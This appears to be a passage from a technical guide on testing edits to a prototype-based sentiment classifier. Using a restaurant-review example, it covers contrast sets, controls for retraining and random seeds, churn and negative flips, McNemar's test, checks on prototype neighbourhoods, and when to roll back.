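Before relying on an edited model, a user needs to know whether the intended predictions changed and which others also changed. Overall accuracy doesn't measure either. A proper test can take several days, and much of the work comes before the edit.

The restaurant classifier treats the name "Oliver's" as a sign of praise. A user wants to delete the prototype that seems responsible, after which the software will retrain the encoder and the output layer together.

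### Writing the tests before the edit

The user first writes down which predictions should change and which should not. Here, the new model should correct at least 70 per cent of the complaints about Oliver's that the old model misclassified. It should change the prediction from positive to negative for no more than 2 per cent of the favourable reviews of Oliver's. Retraining can change hundreds of predictions, and some of the changes are bound to be improvements, so almost any result can pass for a success unless the limits are set in advance.

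The user then collects three sets of reviews:

| Test set | Example | Expected prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Rewordings of the case that prompted the edit | "An hour's wait at Oliver's, and the soup was cold" | Changes to negative |
| Near cases that should keep their label | "An hour's wait at Oliver's, and worth every minute" | Stays positive |
| Unrelated inputs | "Best tacos on the east side" | Stays as it was |

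Researchers who edit facts stored in language models use similar criteria. Generality means an edit carries over to other wordings of the same question, and locality means it doesn't change the answers to other questions. Locality is easy to achieve on inputs far from the edit, such as the New York question put to Revision Transformers, and much harder on inputs close to it. An average can also hide failures of locality, as when Ley and colleagues suppressed sexual content on average but some previously clean texts gained it.

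Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) describe a good way to write near cases in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. They made small changes to examples from ten datasets, usually reversing the correct label. For instance, they turned a negative film review positive by rewriting what it said about the premise, the jokes and the film's connection with its audience. Models scored up to 25 per cent lower on these contrast sets than on the original test sets.

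Gardner and colleagues also measure consistency, the share of contrast sets in which a model gets every text right. This reveals edits that go too far. A model that labels every mention of Oliver's as negative would get all the rewordings right, but it would fail every pair that contains a complaint and a favourable review.

For many datasets, the team could write about 1,000 such cases in a person-week, so 200 would take roughly a day. Even if the new model gets all 200 right, its true error rate on such cases could be as high as 1.5 per cent, since a model with that rate would still do that about one time in twenty. Gardner and colleagues point out that contrast sets can reveal a fault but can't prove that a model has none.

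They also advise against looking at a model's outputs while writing the cases. The same caution applies to an editor who keeps rewording a prototype until the tests pass. That editor needs a second set of cases for the final check, preferably written by someone else.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents CheckList, a method adapted from software testing that helps people think of more cases to test. CheckList has three types of test (*Multimodal Deep Learning*, 2023). A minimum functionality test uses simple examples of one ability, such as "The food was not good." An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't affect the prediction, such as swapping one restaurant's name for another. A directional expectation test makes a change that should affect the prediction in a known way, such as adding "and then we all fell ill". In a user study, people with CheckList wrote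 twice as many tests as people without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

### Controls for retraining and chance

The user saves the old model and runs it twice on the same inputs. The predictions should be identical. If any differ, the cause is the software or hardware, and the user has to fix it before comparing anything else.

In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) trained 180 text classifiers and ran each one under different conditions without changing its weights. Varying the amount of padding, the filler that makes texts in a batch equally long, changed about 10 per cent of the predicted labels. All these changes occurred in GPT-2 classifiers, which were padded on the left, so adding padding changed the position number of every real word. No labels changed in BERT classifiers padded on the right.

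Class probabilities can also change while the labels stay the same. Kasa and colleagues found that some settings changed almost no labels but shifted class probabilities by tens of percentage points. A test of locality that only compares labels would miss this, so the user should record margins as well. The user should also run the old and new models with the same padding, batch size and numerical precision, so that the effects of these settings aren't mistaken for effects of the edit.

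Three further controls separate the edit from the training that follows it:

- Retrain the old model for just as long with its prototypes unedited. This shows how many predictions change because of the extra training alone.
- Make a random edit of the same size, such as deleting another prototype with a similar class weight and a similar number of inputs in its neighbourhood. If this corrects just as many complaints about Oliver's, the choice of prototype didn't matter.
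- Repeat the edit and both controls with several random seeds, which determine such things as the order of the training data. This guards against a result that depends on one lucky run.

Models trained with different seeds can disagree on many predictions. Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases, then repeated the training with new seeds. Average accuracy was 86.03 per cent both times, but 4.17 per cent of the predictions went from right to wrong. An equal share must have gone from wrong to right, so more than 8 per cent changed without any edit.

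The figure is lower for some models and tasks. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a bigger relative of BERT, with five seeds. Pairs of the resulting models disagreed on an average of 1.9 per cent of inputs for short film reviews and about 32 per cent for a small test of choosing causes and effects.

A single run can also fail completely. *Persuasion Index* (2026) reports that one of ten RoBERTa runs never correctly identified a positive example. If that had been the only run after an edit, the user might have blamed the edit.

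Using the same seed for the edited model and its control helps, but it may not remove all the randomness. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues, 2021) describes an image experiment that fixed both the starting weights and the order of the data. Models trained on CPUs then agreed completely, but those trained on GPUs still disagreed on 3.7 per cent of inputs.

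All these models were trained from a common pretrained network or from scratch. Fine-tuning after a prototype edit starts from a trained classifier, so it may change fewer predictions. Refitting only iProto-Trex's output layer is a convex problem, so it should give nearly the same result each time. If refitting that layer without the edit still changes many predictions, the original training probably stopped too early.

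### A small gain that hides 585 changes

Churn is the share of inputs whose predicted class differs between two models. Suppose the user tests the edited model on 30,000 reviews, and it corrects 315 of the old model's errors but misclassifies 270 reviews that the old model got right. The edited model classifies 45 more reviews correctly, so accuracy rises by 0.15 percentage points, but 585 predictions have changed, so churn is 1.95 per cent.

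Researchers call the broken predictions negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) divides their number by the size of the test set, which gives a negative flip rate of 0.9 per cent here. The rate is low partly because the model makes few errors. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) divides the negative flip rate by the new model's error rate instead. If the new model makes 1,863 errors, the update caused 14.5 per cent of them.

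McNemar's test checks whether the rise in accuracy could be chance. It leaves out the 29,415 reviews whose predictions didn't change, because they favour neither model. If corrections and breakages were equally likely, the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of √585, or about 24.2. The observed difference gives

z = (315 − 270) / √(315 + 270) = 45 / √585 ≈ 1.86,

for a two-sided p-value of about 0.06. A difference at least this large would occur about 6 per cent of the time by chance, so the evidence for a gain is suggestive but falls short of the usual 5 per cent threshold.

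The same gain would be far more convincing if the edit had corrected 45 predictions and broken none, because z would then be 6.7. A study of prototype editing should therefore report both the number of predictions corrected and the number broken.

A p-value above 0.05 doesn't show that accuracy stayed the same either. That requires an equivalence test, which checks whether the difference is smaller than a limit set in advance. *Persuasion Index* tests for both difference and equivalence between two versions of a classifier, with accuracies of 53.3 and 51.6 per cent. The p-values were 0.43 and 0.095 respectively, so the data established neither. In the restaurant example, the 90 per cent confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.02 to 0.28 points. If the limit was 0.3 points, the user could therefore conclude that accuracy changed by less than that.

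Neither test shows whether the edit worked. To find out, the user has to separate the reviews that name Oliver's from the rest and compare them with the controls. The table gives invented results for one seed. Of the 1,500 reviews that name the restaurant, 1,425 are favourable and 75 are complaints. The old model got 60 of the complaints wrong.

| New model | Oliver's: corrected, broken | Other reviews: corrected, broken | Total changed |
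|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | 45, 30 | 270, 240 | 585 |
| Retrained without an edit | 4, 3 | 245, 235 | 487 |
| Random prototype deleted | 6, 5 | 265, 250 | 526 |

Retraining probably caused most of the 510 changes in other reviews, since retraining without the edit changed 480. In reviews of Oliver's, by contrast, 75 predictions changed, compared with 7 and 11 in the controls. The edit corrected 45 of the 60 misclassified complaints (75 per cent), which meets the target. But if all 30 predictions it broke were for favourable reviews, it turned 2.1 per cent of favourable reviews negative, just over the limit.

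With five seeds, the user can check whether the edited model corrects more complaints than its control in all five pairs. If the edit had no effect, this would happen about one time in 32. The user should test all the models on the same reviews. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) reports that one method's churn varied by up to 5.6 percentage points with the choice of test examples, while differences between methods on the same examples varied by at most 3.9 points.

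In *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues (2024) found that nearly equally good models often disagree on most of the inputs whose predictions change when a model is updated. Before making the edit, the user can therefore train several unedited copies and mark the reviews they classify differently. If the prediction for a marked review changes after the edit, that is weak evidence about the edit, but a change on a review where all the copies agreed deserves a closer look.

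### Checking weights and neighbours

After adding or replacing a prototype, the user should check that its class weight favours the intended class and is large enough to affect predictions. Ming and colleagues count a ProSeNet prototype as effective if its largest class weight is more than a tenth of the largest weight in the model. In a model whose largest weight is 8, a new prototype with a weight of 0.3 would fail this test. The user should also multiply the weight by the prototype's similarity to each review it is meant to affect, then compare the result with that review's margin.

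The neighbourhoods of the unedited prototypes need checking too. One ProSeNet prototype is a review with praise for the pizza and a complaint about extremely slow delivery. Its neighbours include a review with praise for the service and a complaint about bland food, and another in which the food is good but overpriced. The prototype evidently represents reviews that turn from praise to complaint, whatever the subject. If an edit elsewhere left it with only neighbours about slow delivery, its role in the model would have changed.

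ProtoSteer's comparison view shows how neighbourhoods change, but the user also needs a list of the individual inputs. Suppose a prototype has 300 neighbours before the edit and 280 after it, with 240 in common. The overlap is 240 of 340 distinct inputs, or 71 per cent. If retraining without the edit gives an overlap of 73 per cent, retraining explains nearly all the change. If it gives 95 per cent, the edit has probably changed what the prototype represents.

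The check is simpler if the encoder and the other prototypes are frozen. Inputs can then leave a deleted prototype or join a new one, but they can't move between two unedited prototypes. If any do, the code has a mistake or the settings differ.

### Checking whether the removed pattern still matters

The test set may contain only 75 complaints about Oliver's, but the user can create more by inserting the name into complaints about other restaurants. Each needs three versions, one with "Oliver's", one with "the restaurant" and one with an unfamiliar name such as "Bella's". The unfamiliar name is needed as a control because any proper name may move the embedding a little.

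Suppose "Oliver's" raises the positive score by an average of 0.80 compared with "the restaurant", and "Bella's" raises it by 0.10. The 0.70 difference is specific to "Oliver's", so deleting the prototype has not removed the pattern. The user should also count how many predictions change and look at the largest shifts.

The reverse test removes the name "Oliver's" from real reviews of the restaurant. If the model still labels complaints as positive, it may be relying on the chef's name or a signature dish. The user can insert and remove these terms in the same way.

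The position of the name may also matter, so the sentences should vary in structure and include negations and questions. Xie and colleagues applied CheckList to updated language models and found that the distribution of new errors was related to the linguistic phenomenon being tested.

Event logs require more care, because inserting or deleting a fault code can produce a sequence that no vehicle would generate. An engineer should check the altered logs, or the test may measure how the model handles impossible inputs.

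### Edits by several people

Two edits can each pass every test alone but fail when combined. Suppose one user deletes a prototype that adds 1.2 to a review's margin, and another deletes one that adds 1.0. If the review's margin was 2.0, it keeps its label after either deletion alone but loses it after both. Retraining makes such combinations harder to predict, because the model may have passed the tests after each deletion by using the other prototype in place of the deleted one.

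With two edits, the team can test four versions of the model: the original, each edit alone, and both together. Ten edits have 1,024 possible combinations, which is too many to test. The team can instead test each edit alone and then all ten together. If the combined model fails, the team can leave out one edit at a time to find the cause, which takes ten more runs.

Some conflicts arise because users disagree about labels. One user may consider "We waited an hour, but the lamb was superb" positive while another considers it negative, and no test of the model can settle the disagreement. If each user writes down the predictions they expect before editing, the conflict shows up as one review with two required labels, and the team can resolve it before anyone retrains the model.

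The same lists help catch mistaken edits. The team keeps every user's test cases and reruns them after each later edit, so a new user can't unknowingly undo an earlier correction. Someone other than the editor should label a sample of the affected inputs without seeing either model's predictions. Otherwise, an editor who has misunderstood a fault code will write tests that repeat the mistake, and the edit will pass them all.

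### When to roll back

The team should restore the old model if the new one exceeds a limit set before the edit or if the unwanted pattern still has a substantial effect. It should usually apply the limit on near cases first, because mistakes there affect inputs similar to those the user was trying to help. In the Oliver's example, 2.1 per cent is so close to the limit of 2 per cent that the team should use results from other seeds to decide.

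After restoring the saved model, the team should run the original tests again, in case the padding or precision has changed since.

A less drastic option is to retrain with a penalty for departing from the old model. Xie and colleagues penalised differences from the old model's probabilities, but only on training examples that the old model had classified correctly and the new one had not. When they changed only the seed, this reduced negative flips on the paraphrase task from 4.17 to 1.72 per cent. The penalty doesn't directly discourage corrections of the old model's errors, so it suits prototype edits. It could still restore a spurious pattern, because the old model may have classified many favourable reviews of Oliver's correctly only because of the name. Leaving those reviews out of the penalty would reduce this risk.

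A majority vote among five models did even better on that task, with 1.23 per cent negative flips. But five models with ten prototypes each would give users 50 prototypes to read, which defeats much of the purpose of a prototype classifier.

*Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg, 2023) proposes combining the predictions of the old and new models when a model is updated with new data. This could also reduce unwanted changes after an edit made for readability, but it is a poor choice for removing a spurious pattern, because the old model still contains the pattern.

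### Symptoms, causes and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The same model gives different predictions on the same inputs | Padding, batch size or precision differs | Fix the settings and repeat the comparison |
| The edited case changes but its rewordings don't | The encoder places the rewordings too far from the prototype | Try a more typical sentence or add labelled rewordings to the training data |
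| Near cases change along with the target cases | The prototype is too broad, or the encoder can't separate the two groups | Add a contrasting prototype or retrain the encoder on labelled pairs |
| Unrelated predictions change as often as in the unedited control | Retraining is unstable | Freeze the encoder or penalise negative flips |
| Unrelated predictions change much more often than in the controls | The class weights or neighbourhoods of other prototypes have shifted | Find the prototypes that moved, then revise the edit or roll back |
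| A new prototype has almost no effect | Its class weight is near zero, or few inputs lie close to it | Set a minimum weight or choose a sentence closer to the target inputs |
| A new prototype supports the wrong class | Similar sentences occur mostly in that class | Choose a less ambiguous sentence |
| The removed pattern still shifts predictions | Other prototypes or the encoder have taken it over | Remove the pattern from the training data and retrain |
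| Removing the pattern from inputs has no effect, but the errors remain | The model uses a related cue | Test other names, dishes or events in the affected inputs |
| The benefit appears with only one seed | Chance | Run more seeds and keep the old model in the meantime |
| Edits work separately but fail together | They affect the same inputs | Leave out one edit at a time and retest |
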